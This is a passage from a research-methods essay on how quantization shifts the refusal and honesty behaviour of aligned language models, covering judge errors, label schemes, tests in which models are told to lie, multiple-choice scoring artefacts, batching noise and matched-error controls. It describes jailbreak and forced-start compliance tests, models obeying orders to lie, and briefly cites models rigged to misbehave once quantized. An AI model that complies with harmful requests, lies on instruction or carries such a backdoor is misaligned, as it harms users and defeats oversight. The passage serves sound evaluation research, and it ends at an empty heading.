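In the last row, the quantized aligned model seems to have almost become its base, although it actually still refuses five times as often. Two fairly ordinary faults are enough to produce this result, since the judge counts a quarter of the base models' non-refusals as refusals and misses refusals that quantization has reworded. If the judge instead missed refusals in the base models' untidy replies, A and B would look further apart than they are.

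### Four labels, checked on all four models

A simple split between refused and complied has no place for a base model's rambling or a damaged model's gibberish. Four labels would cover most cases:

| Label | What the reply does | A borderline case that belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines the request, in any wording | Declines and offers a safe alternative |
| Harmful compliance | Gives the harmful content | Apologises first, then gives it |
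| Harmless non-refusal | Makes sense but neither declines nor gives harmful content | Repeats the request or adds others like it |
| Incoherent | Consists mostly of gibberish or repetition | Begins with "I'm sorry", then repeats one word |

Each of the four models then has a rate for each label. If Q(A) loses refusals and Q(B) doesn't change, the other three rates show whether the lost refusals became harmful answers, harmless rambling or noise. The result would suggest convergence only if Q(A)'s mix of labels were close to Q(B)'s.

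The human labels should come from all four models, and from both prompt formats if the study uses two. Annotators shouldn't know which model wrote a reply, although a base model's rambling will sometimes identify it. An efficient way to choose replies is to sort each model's replies by automatic label, sample randomly from every group, and weight the results by group size. A simple random sample of a few hundred replies would contain few refusals from a base model that refuses only 10% of requests. Replies on which two judges disagree deserve extra attention, as do prompts whose label flips between models. Abbas and colleagues suggest labelling the flipped replies at both precisions, since these test their assumption directly.

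Under this equation, if A refuses 90% of requests, missing one more of every hundred refusals lowers its measured rate by 0.9 points, while wrongly counting one more of every hundred other replies as a refusal raises it by only 0.1 points. For a base model that refuses 10%, the two figures are swapped. Annotators should therefore look mainly for missed refusals in A and for replies wrongly counted as refusals in B.

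Once each model has its own sensitivity and specificity, a researcher can solve the first equation for the true rate:

π = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For B in the last row of the earlier table, this gives (0.32 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10, and for Q(A) it gives 0.50. The corrected retained gap is 0.50 again. The correction depends on how accurately the human labels estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the estimated specificity on B were 80% instead of 75%, B's corrected rate would be 16%. With 50 human-labelled refusals from each of two models and a judge that finds about 80% of them, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity is roughly ±16 percentage points, wide enough to contain most of the effects in these audits.

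## Honesty in quantized models: false answers, misleading prompts and multiple-choice scoring

Tests of honesty often give a model fixed answers to choose from, such as "True" and "False", so that no judge has to label free text. This removes the judge's errors but introduces others, because quantization can change which answer a model prefers for reasons unrelated to truth. Many of these tests also measure knowledge rather than honesty.

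### True answers and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest but wrong. When quantization lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, the model may have become less honest or may have lost some facts, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A separate pressure prompt makes a false statement convenient, for example by asking for a press statement on behalf of someone the facts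 embarrass. A judge model then extracts the claim from each reply. The researchers measure honesty by comparing the claim made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a change in one does not reliably indicate a change in the other.

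MASK doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model has no consistent belief, which could make a damaged model look more honest. Suppose a model has a consistent belief on 90% of the examples and lies on 40% of those, or 36% of the total. If quantization cuts the share with consistent beliefs to 60%, and the model lies on 45% of those, its overall rate of lying falls to 27%, even though it now lies more often when it has a belief to contradict. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also gives a normalized MASK score that covers only cases with an identifiable belief, which is the better figure for comparing a model at different precisions.

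### Telling quantized models to lie

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used 4-bit builds made with AWQ and GPTQ, and 2-bit builds made with AQLM, which replaces small groups of weights with entries from learned tables called codebooks. Most of the 2-bit builds had also undergone further training, called PV tuning.

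The models had to answer "True" or "False" to 3,167 simple statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements. Harder versions added "not" to a statement or joined two statements with "and" or "or". These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Bits | Plain | With "not" | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 16 | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 55.9% |
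| The same, AWQ | 4 | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| The same, GPTQ | 4 | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 59.4% |
| The same, AQLM, one codebook | 2 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 48.8% |
| The same, AQLM, two codebooks | 2 | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-72B base, AQLM | 2 | 98.2% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2-72B chat, AQLM | 2 | 98.5% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 68.7% |

At 4 bits the small Llama lost little, though AWQ lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on "and" statements from 91.8% to 73.7%. The damage at 2 bits was much larger in the small Llama than in the models with 70 billion parameters or more. (The text of the paper blames the one-codebook build for the worst losses, but the published accuracies are lower for the two-codebook build.)

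The two Qwen2 rows are a rare direct comparison of Q(B) with Q(A). On plain statements the models score almost the same, but both are close to 100%, so there was little room for a gap. On statements with "not", the chat model is 7 points ahead, too large a gap to be sampling noise with this many statements. The two had therefore not fully converged, although the gap might reflect how well a base model follows a true-or-false instruction. Fu and colleagues give no 16-bit scores for the base model, so the retained gap can't be calculated.

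The team then put a sentence before the task telling the model to be honest, to judge neutrally or to lie, using six wordings of each instruction. Accuracy stayed high and steady with the honest and neutral wordings, but it varied widely and often fell when the model was told to lie.

Fu and colleagues present this as a weakness of quantized models in their abstract, but they report in their results that orders to lie had this effect at full precision, 4 bits and 2 bits alike. They leave for future work the question of whether quantization makes models more susceptible.

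### Dishonesty, obedience or lost knowledge?

It would be odd to call these false answers dishonest. By MASK's definition, a lie must be intended to make someone believe it, but here the reader asked the model to lie. Ren and colleagues excluded such prompts from MASK for much the same reason, since a model that says the Moon is made of cheese on request isn't deceiving anyone.

Lost knowledge doesn't explain the 4-bit results either, because the same builds answered correctly when given a neutral instruction. It may explain part of the fall at 2 bits, where the small Llama did badly even when it wasn't told to lie.

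Rounding may also change how much a model favours the word "True" or "False". Abbas and colleagues found such a shift on a set of yes-or-no questions, 62% of which have "Yes" as the correct answer. Llama-3.2-1B answered "Yes" to 48% of them at 16 bits and 38% at 4 bits, and its accuracy fell by 6.1 points. A similar shift toward one word could have lowered some of the accuracies in the table without the models losing any facts.

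The simplest explanation of the false answers at 4 bits is obedience to the order to lie. Showing that quantization increases obedience would take a different measure, because the same accuracy under that order can have different causes. A model that is right 97% of the time would score 3% if it always obeyed and 97% if it always ignored the order, but a score near 50% could come from obeying half the time or from guessing.

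It would help to count, at each precision, how many of a model's answers to neutral prompts reverse when the prompt orders it to lie. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) uses 537 items that order the model to deceive and 263 that order it to be honest, which can serve as a control. A researcher could also add a harmless instruction, such as answering "blue" for true and "green" for false. If a quantized model follows both this instruction and the order to lie more often than the unquantized model does, it has become more obedient in general rather than more willing to lie.

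To support their claim that the models still "know" the truth, Fu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the models' activations just before the answer. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't rely on the vocabulary of one topic. With activations from the upper layers, it was right nearly 100% of the time for both Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ build, whether the prompt asked for honesty or lies.

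This is good evidence that 4-bit rounding preserved the information. It doesn't show that the model uses that information when it answers, and the result may not extend beyond simple facts. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), a different internal signal, meant to flag errors, did barely better than chance on models' confident wrong answers to TruthfulQA.

Classifiers like this are also of little use for testing convergence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction separating true from false statements is very similar in a base model and its fine-tuned version. A truth classifier would therefore probably work about equally well in A and B, leaving no difference for quantization to reduce.

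### One question, three results

Multiple-choice tests raise a further problem, because the effect of quantization can depend on how the researcher reads off the model's choice.

HaluEval tests whether a model prefers a correct answer to a made-up one. In an invented example of this style, a passage explains that the Nile flows north through Egypt to the Mediterranean, and the question asks which sea it reaches. The options are "the Mediterranean" and "the Red Sea near Suez".

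In cloze scoring, the researcher gives the model the passage, the question and the word "Answer:", without listing the options. The researcher then scores each option by its log-probability as a continuation, either summed or averaged over its tokens. Summing favours short answers because every extra token lowers the total.

In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A and B, and the model's answer is whichever letter it finds more likely. Suppose the correct option has two tokens and the false one has six:

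| Scoring rule | Full precision | 4 bits | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze, summed | −2.0 against −4.2, right | −2.0 against −6.6, right | None |
| Cloze, averaged | −1.0 against −0.7, wrong | −1.0 against −1.1, right | Improvement |
| Lettered, correct option first | A at 60%, right | A at 45%, wrong | Harm |

The first number in each cloze cell is for the correct option. Rounding made the false answer less likely, which changes the averaged result but not the summed one. It also made the model more likely to choose the second letter.

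For SmolLM2-1.7B, the scoring rule determined whether 4-bit rounding appeared to raise or lower accuracy. Abbas and colleagues scored the model on the same 2,000 HaluEval questions under each rule. After rounding, accuracy rose by 9.8 points with averaged cloze scoring and by a non-significant 0.8 points with summed cloze scoring. With lettered scoring, it fell by 13.6 points when the correct answer was always first. The fall averaged 7.3 points over both orders of the options, so it must have been only about 1 point when the correct answer was last.

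The choice of scoring method mattered for other models too. The team measured 64 changes in accuracy under each scoring method, covering eight models, two precisions and four sets of questions. The changes under averaged cloze scoring and lettered scoring had a rank correlation of only 0.10.

Some of that disagreement is noise, since even two noisy measurements of the same change won't match perfectly. To estimate how much, the researchers split the questions at random into halves and correlated the changes measured on each half. The correlation was 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring. The highest correlation to expect between the two methods is then

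√(0.70 × 0.84) ≈ 0.77

so noise can't account for a correlation as low as 0.10. Averaged and summed cloze scoring correlated at 0.60, close to their own ceiling of 0.62.

Position preference explains part of the disagreement. At full precision, SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% on HaluEval with the correct answer first and 0.5% with it last, so it was choosing A almost regardless of the question. TinyLlama preferred the second position, scoring 18.8% with the correct answer first and 80.2% with it last. Rounding to 4 bits made five of the eight models choose the first option more often and three less often. But when Abbas and colleagues averaged over enough orders for every option to appear once in each position, the correlation with cloze scoring was still only 0.13, so the two methods must also differ for some other reason.

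Lettered scoring could make Q(A) and Q(B) falsely appear to converge. If both models always chose the first option and the correct answer always came first, both would score 100% and look equally truthful, even though their answers didn't depend on the question. Cloze scoring avoids this problem, but differences in how the models treat long answers could still affect the scores. Storing the log-probability and token count of every option makes it easy to apply both cloze rules afterwards.

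### TruthfulQA after rounding

The best-supported finding on TruthfulQA is that 4-bit rounding changes scores little. Abbas and colleagues used MC1, the version with one correct answer per question, and found no significant change in any of their 48 cloze tests. With 4-bit rounding, the largest score change in the first run was 1.3 points, although up to 8.1% of a model's answers flipped between right and wrong. With lettered scoring, 10 of 32 tests showed significant changes, but the released version lists the correct answer first, and most of these changes are consistent with shifts in which answer position the models prefer.

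Fu and colleagues also saw small losses at 4 bits in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B's MC1 score fell from 38.6% to 36.5% with AWQ and 36.3% with GPTQ. The two 2-bit builds scored lower, at 31.9% and 30.6%.

Their results for written answers are harder to interpret. GPT-4o rated whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. One 2-bit Llama build was truthful 59.7% of the time, almost the same as the original's 60.1%, but 44.2% of its answers were informative, compared with 27.5% of the original's. The prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, and that reply counts as truthful but uninformative. The 2-bit build may have given more informative answers simply because it followed this instruction less often.

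Fu and colleagues multiply the truthful and informative rates to get an overall score. The score rose from 16.5% for the original to 26.4% for the 2-bit build, so the 2-bit build appears better. Multiplying is a poor way to combine the rates because the product can differ from the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. In the original, 60.1% of answers were truthful and 27.5% were informative, so that share could be anywhere from 0% to 27.5%. Counting those answers directly would be more useful.

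### When the base model scores higher

The alignment gap is usually large for refusal, but often not for truthfulness. In the *BitDelta* results, Llama-2-7B and its chat version were only 6.4 points apart on TruthfulQA. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for adjusting the strength of alignment, and even the stronger setting raised a Llama-3.1-8B model's TruthfulQA score only from 54.3 to 61.1.

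Aligned models can be less accurate than their base models on plain factual questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 questions to five base models and their aligned versions. The base model was more accurate in every pair, by 7.6 to 10.7 points. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a base model also outperformed its fine-tuned version on every kind of fact tested.

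These gaps show what a one-point error in the difference between Q(A) and Q(B) does to the retained gap:

| Models and test | Base | Aligned | Alignment gap | Effect of a one-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 38.96 | 45.32 | 6.4 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 45.9 | 37.9 | −8.0 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 55.3 | 45.6 | −9.7 | 0.10 |
| The invented refusal example | 10 | 90 | 80 | 0.01 |

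In Kurt's results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.8 to 54.1 at about 3 bits. Suppose its base model scored 53.8 before quantization, a still smaller gap of one point. If the quantized base scored 53.1, the retained gap would be 1, and quantization would seem to have preserved the whole difference. The retained gap would be 0 if the quantized base scored 54.1, and −1, a complete reversal, if it scored 55.1. A two-point change in one score would therefore be enough to move the result from full preservation to complete reversal.

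When the gap is negative, a loss of factual knowledge in the base model can be mistaken for convergence. If quantization lowered the Llama-3.1 base's score on factual questions by ten points and didn't change the aligned model's, both would score about 45%. The retained gap would be close to zero and both models might still write good sentences, so the aligned model would seem to have moved toward the base even though it hadn't changed.

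The prompt may also explain much of the gap. Huang and colleagues gave the base models a few worked examples and the aligned models their chat templates. They then gave three aligned models the base models' prompt and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. For Llama-3-8B, the base model made 18 confident errors, and the aligned model made 637 with its template and 108 with the base model's prompt. Dropping the template removed 85% of the increase over the base model for Llama-3-8B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, but these counts support that only for Mistral-7B, where just over half of the increase remained without the template. Their counts also vary between tables, with 50 confident errors for the Qwen3-8B base model in one and 92 in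 another.

The gap between base and aligned models is larger in the variety of their answers than in their accuracy. *The Alignment Tax* sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, both at 4 bits, and grouped answers with similar wording. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.3 groups per question, and the aligned model's into 3.6. The two models therefore still differed widely in variety at 4 bits, though variety doesn't measure whether the answers were true.

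### What honesty can mean for a base model

If a question about a popular myth appears on a web page, the most likely continuation may well repeat the myth. A base model that repeats it has made a reasonable prediction of the page, and calling its answer a lie would assume that the model is trying to inform someone.

MASK's pressure prompts have this problem. One of the six kinds listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) gives the model a draft containing falsehoods and asks it to carry on writing. An aligned model that repeats the falsehoods may have given in to the request instead of stating the facts, while a base model is just continuing the text. Q(A) and Q(B) might differ in the same way, so equal rates of "lying" would be weak evidence of convergence.

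Beliefs in MASK's limited sense are easier to compare. A researcher can ask all four models the same neutral question in several wordings, using a plain layout, and check whether each model consistently favors the same answer. Comparing the log-probabilities of a true and a false answer is better than sampling, because the phrasing of base models' answers varies so much.

The same measure can show how far misleading text sways each model. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and let the margin be the log-probability of "Canberra" minus that of "Sydney". The researcher records the margin once after neutral text and once after a draft brochure that calls Sydney the capital. These figures are invented:

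| Model | Margin after neutral text | Margin after misleading text | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Q(A) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Q(B) | 1.7 | −1.2 | 2.9 |

All four models prefer the true answer after neutral text, so they have kept the fact. The misleading text lowers B's margin by 2.5 more than A's, and Q(B)'s by 1.7 more than Q(A)'s, so the retained gap is 1.7/2.5 = 0.68. Quantization has made the aligned model easier to mislead, and in that respect more like its base, without much loss of knowledge. A real test would need many facts, each with true and false answers of the same token length, so that the choice between summing and averaging over tokens doesn't matter.

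The brochure may act as evidence and change a model's belief, so a fall in the margin isn't quite dishonesty. Ren and colleagues avoid such prompts for this reason. But the calculation is the same for all four models and doesn't require any of them to follow an instruction.

Perplexity is less suitable, even though it is easy to compute for every model. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) found that it tracked subject knowledge well in base models but was unreliable in aligned ones. Counting how often a model replies "I have no comment" can also mislead, since a base model may give that reply only because the prompt's examples contain it.

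## Matched perturbations: telling a real shift from noise, and why reading outputs misleads

Almost any change to a model's weights will alter some of its replies, so a few changed replies are weak evidence about quantization. Kaya's study of three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, therefore compares the 4-bit builds with two kinds of control: an 8-bit build, which has much smaller rounding errors, and a set of 16-bit copies with artificial errors as large as those of 4-bit rounding. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

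### Two shifts in opposite directions

The study has two settings. In the forced start, each model received 562 harmful requests, and Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for it to continue. In the free start, the model received the 400 jailbreak prompts described earlier and wrote the whole reply itself. These are the changes in the share of harmful or compliant replies at 4 bits, in percentage points:

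| Model | Forced start, judge | Forced start, human labels | Free start, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's rise in the forced start and Llama's fall in the free start were significant after correction for the number of tests. In the forced start, the shift pooled across the three models was not significant, so reporting only the pooled result would have hidden Qwen's rise.

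Llama's fall appeared again with a second judge, Llama Guard (7.2 points), and with another set of harmful requests (5.0 points). But when Kaya opened Llama's replies to the same 400 prompts with a generic phrase of agreement, the shift almost disappeared (−1.3 points). Quantization had apparently changed how Llama's replies began, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens.

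### Why the human labels gave a larger shift

For the forced start, Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand. Each page showed a request with the original's reply and the 4-bit build's reply in random order, without naming either. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two replies different labels, plus 25 random pairs from the 68 in which it had called both replies harmful and 25 from the 393 in which it had called both harmless.

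In 34 of the 101 split pairs, only the 4-bit model's reply was harmful, and in 9, only the original's was. The net difference is 25 of 562 prompts, or 4.4 points. The other 15 points must come from pairs where the judge found no difference. Each labelled pair from the group of 393 represents nearly 16 prompts, so a single pair can move the estimate by 2.8 points, and about five would account for most of the 15. This is why the 95% interval is so wide, from 6.0 to 33.4 points. The evidence that Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful in this setting is good, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

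The judge probably missed harm because so many replies were cut off. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies reached that limit. Many opened like a refusal and were cut off soon after they began to comply. The judge tended to look for the harmful content itself, while Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly started to give that content. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the complete ones.

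A length limit could also create a false shift if quantization made a model take longer to get to the point. Kaya tested this by tripling the limit on 150 prompts. Qwen2.5-3B's shift went from 4.0 to 6.0 points and Llama's stayed at −10.7, so the limit probably didn't produce either shift. A base model may hit the limit more often than a chat model because it has had less training in when to stop, so comparing all four models would require the same check on each.

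The labels have other weaknesses. Kaya was the only human annotator, and only the forced start has human labels. The main judge was a 4-bit model from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B. Shewale and colleagues found that quantized chat models can be erratic judges, so an unquantized judge would be safer.

### What an 8-bit copy changes

An 8-bit build predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, so it gives a useful noise floor. It shows how much replies and labels can change when the model is nearly the same. Kaya's figures for the forced start are:

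| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | Labels changed at 8 bits | Shift at 8 bits | Labels changed at 4 bits | Shift at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts was significant. In the 4-bit Llama, nearly one label in five changed but the overall rate stayed the same, so counting changed replies can be misleading.

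Kaya attributes the changed labels to greedy decoding. A tiny error can flip a close choice between two tokens, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. This is especially common after a forced start, which leaves many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

Reading sample replies can mislead. The 8-bit Llama's label changed on about 57 of the 562 prompts. Given the shift of −1.2 points, about 25 replies must have gone from harmless to harmful and 32 the other way. Someone arguing that 8-bit quantization destroys Llama's safety training could choose from those 25 real examples. Even a reader who compared ten random pairs of replies would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one changed label.

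Multiple-choice answers show the same kind of noise. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) rounded Qwen3-0.6B to 8 bits, which changed 5.0% of its answers but moved its accuracy only from 49.6% to 49.5%.

Random sampling adds more noise. In the forced start, two sampled runs of the same 16-bit Llama disagreed on 18.9% of labels, and a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%, so with one sampled reply per prompt, the quantized model looks like a second run of the original. Kaya then compared three runs of each build, which can reveal changes in run-to-run variation that a single reply per prompt can't. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's labels varied more between runs than the original's did, but the 4-bit Llama's did not clearly vary more.

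### When the software changes the answers

The noise floor depends on the software that runs the model as well as on the number of bits. Kaya's software added no noise of its own, but other set-ups are less stable.

Programs usually process several prompts at once, in a batch, and pad the shorter ones to the length of the longest. Changing the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because it rounds each sum, the last digits of the result can differ. In *Measurement Artifacts*, Abbas and colleagues test how much this matters for LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method that rounds activations as well as weights. They gave six small models the same 500 questions in different batch arrangements. Rearranging the batch changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit answers and at most 0.6% of the 16-bit ones, while repeating the same arrangement changed no answers.

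Across the six models, rearranging the batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as going from 16 bits to 8 bits did. In two of them, rearranging changed more answers than quantization. Padding had a similar effect. When the team scored questions one at a time, adding padding changed 2.2% to 5.6% of 8-bit answers in the three models it tested.

The batch effect in LLM.int8() probably comes from rounding the activations. A small difference in an activation's last digits can push it over a rounding boundary, where the difference becomes a full step. Keeping the activations at 16 bits removed the effect in all six models. LLM.int8() also handles unusually large activations separately and selects them based on the whole batch, but switching that step off left the effect in five of the six models. NF4 rounds only the weights, and rearranging the batch changed at most 0.4% of its answers.

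Prompt order can also change refusals. SmolLM2-1.7B responded to 520 harmful requests twice, once in the original order and once in a shuffled one. The refusal label changed on 35 requests at 8 bits and on one at 16 bits. Of the 35 changes, 20 went one way and 15 the other, so they nearly cancelled out, and the refusal rate was 9 to 10 points higher at 8 bits than at 16 in both orders. An overall shift can therefore be reliable even when batching partly determines which prompts flip. Abbas and colleagues recommend running one prompt at a time, or at least using the same batches and padding at every precision.

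A researcher who tests a model through an online service usually can't do either. According to a summary by Simon Willison, a software developer, the company Thinking Machines Lab found that identical requests get different answers mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size.

Batching causes far fewer real changes in refusal than 4-bit rounding does, at least in small unquantized models. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were genuine. Most of the others were scorer errors, such as failing to recognise a reworded refusal. The corrected rate of change was about 0.16%, though this relies on a single reviewer's judgement. In a separate test, Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had seemed to change with batching. Standard vLLM, a program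 for serving models to many users, reproduced 22 of the changes, and a version that does its arithmetic the same way for every batch size reproduced none.

Simply restarting a program can matter too. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* gave its two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, the same 2,400 decisions to make. This is how many changed:

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
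|---|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp, 16 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Restarting vLLM, 16 bits | 0 | 4 |
| Restarting vLLM, 8-bit FP8 build | 5 | 0 |
| Restarting vLLM, 4-bit NVFP4 build | 20 | 22 |
| Switching to another program, 16 bits | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| From 16 bits to 8-bit Q8_0, both in llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| From 16 bits to 4-bit Q4_K_M, both in llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| From 16 bits to 4-bit NVFP4, both in vLLM | 139 | 136 |

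Restarting the NVFP4 build changed about as many decisions as 8-bit quantization did in llama.cpp. But restarting llama.cpp changed no decisions, so the NVFP4 result is not a reason to dismiss the 8-bit changes as noise. A build's noise floor has to be measured on that build, in the program that runs it.

One repeat may not be enough to reveal how much results vary between runs. When the researchers started the 27B model's NVFP4 build a third time, it differed from the second run on only 4 decisions but from the first on 22. The effects of changing program and precision also can't simply be added together. The 27B model's FP8 build differed from the 16-bit model on 39 decisions when both ran in the same program, but on only 33 when the 16-bit model ran in a different one. All four models in a test of convergence should therefore run in the same program.

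### Errors as large as the rounding error

An 8-bit build shows what a small disturbance does, but not whether a 4-bit shift comes from the particular rounding errors or would follow from any disturbance of the same size. Kaya tested this by building copies with matched errors.

The first step is to subtract each original weight from its rounded value. For the block of four weights used earlier, this gives errors of 0, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.04. Each control adds a different set of errors to the original weights:

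| Copy | Errors added in this example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 0, −0.03, 0.01, −0.04 | Does the method reproduce the 4-bit build? |
| Reversed | 0, 0.03, −0.01, 0.04 | Does the opposite error have the opposite effect? |
| Shuffled | −0.04, 0, −0.03, 0.01 | Does it matter which weight gets which error? |
| Gaussian | 0.03, −0.02, −0.02, 0.03 | Would random noise of the same size do the same? |
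| Half | 0, −0.015, 0.005, −0.02 | Does a smaller error have a smaller effect? |
| Double | 0, −0.06, 0.02, −0.08 | Does a larger error have a larger effect? |

Gaussian noise is noise that follows a bell curve. Apart from the half and double versions, every copy has the same overall error size, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Kaya shuffled errors within groups of 64 weights and matched the Gaussian noise to each row of a weight matrix. All the copies stay at 16 bits, which avoids a second rounding.

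Kaya ran the full set on the two combinations of model and setting that had shifted. The results are in percentage points:

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
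| Half | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Adding the real quantization error to the 16-bit weights reproduced both shifts, so the software that handles 4-bit weights didn't cause them. The copies with reversed errors shifted in the opposite direction. Neither differed significantly from the original, but both differed clearly from the real build. If any damage of this size made Llama refuse more, the reversed errors should have done so too.

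The real and reversed copies also allow a rough split of Llama's shift. The part that changes sign with the error is half the difference between the two results, or −7.0 points. The part that stays the same is half their sum, or −3.3 points. So up to a third of Llama's shift might be a general response to damage.

The six random copies averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, and neither average differed significantly from zero. This counts against the idea that any change to the weights shifts each model in one direction. A general loss of ability is also a poor explanation, since the random copies predicted text about as badly as the 4-bit builds or somewhat worse.

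The half-size error made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, a significant change, but raised its perplexity on the original model's own harmless replies by only about 0.5%. The full-size error raised perplexity by about 4%, nearly eight times as much, while the behavioural shift less than doubled. Anyone who relies on perplexity can therefore miss small errors that change how often a model refuses.

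### Rounding-specific, or just one draw?

Kaya concludes that both shifts are "rounding-specific". They do depend on which errors the weights received, but so would shifts caused by random errors. If a model's behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the error, reversing any fixed set of errors should reverse the effect, and halving the errors should roughly halve it. The first Gaussian copy made Llama comply 6.5 points more often, with an interval that excluded zero, and that shift was specific to its own noise in the same sense.

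A harder test is whether rounding moves behaviour further than random errors usually do. Llama's six random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is about 9 points from their average, a little under two standard deviations. The real build is the most extreme of the seven results, but there would be a one in seven chance of that even if rounding were another random draw. The same is true of Qwen2.5-3B, although its real build stands out more. Kaya chose these two cases because the real build had shifted, which makes an extreme result more likely.

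The published interval for the difference between Llama's real build and the random average, −12.3 to −5.9 points, accounts for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors, so it makes the difference look more certain than it is. Kaya acknowledges that six draws give only a rough idea of the effects matched errors can have.

Other 4-bit methods don't show a consistent shift toward the base model either. AWQ moved Qwen2.5-3B by 4.8 points, much like the default build, but moved Llama by only 1.0. Q4_K_M didn't move either model significantly, though it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of their labels. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points but hardly affected Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start. If quantization returned models to their base by a general mechanism, we would expect these results to agree more.

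Whether random noise can substitute for rounding error seems to depend on the model, the quantizer and the measure. According to Kaya, *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) found that artificial errors of matched size affected general performance similarly in some model families and differently in others. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that rotating the activations before rounding makes the error much more like noise, and that the error's size then accounts for most of the remaining damage. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) studied models that attackers had rigged to misbehave once quantized. There, the direction of the change mattered a great deal, and shuffling it within each layer made the researchers' repair much less effective.

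Khan and T show why a single noisy copy isn't enough to compare rounding against. They tested how well disagreement between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B predicted wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A copy with 4-bit rounding scored 0.550. Three copies with matched Gaussian noise averaged 0.597 but ranged from 0.531 to 0.649, so one noisy copy could have made rounding look either better or worse than noise.

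### Reading replies without being misled

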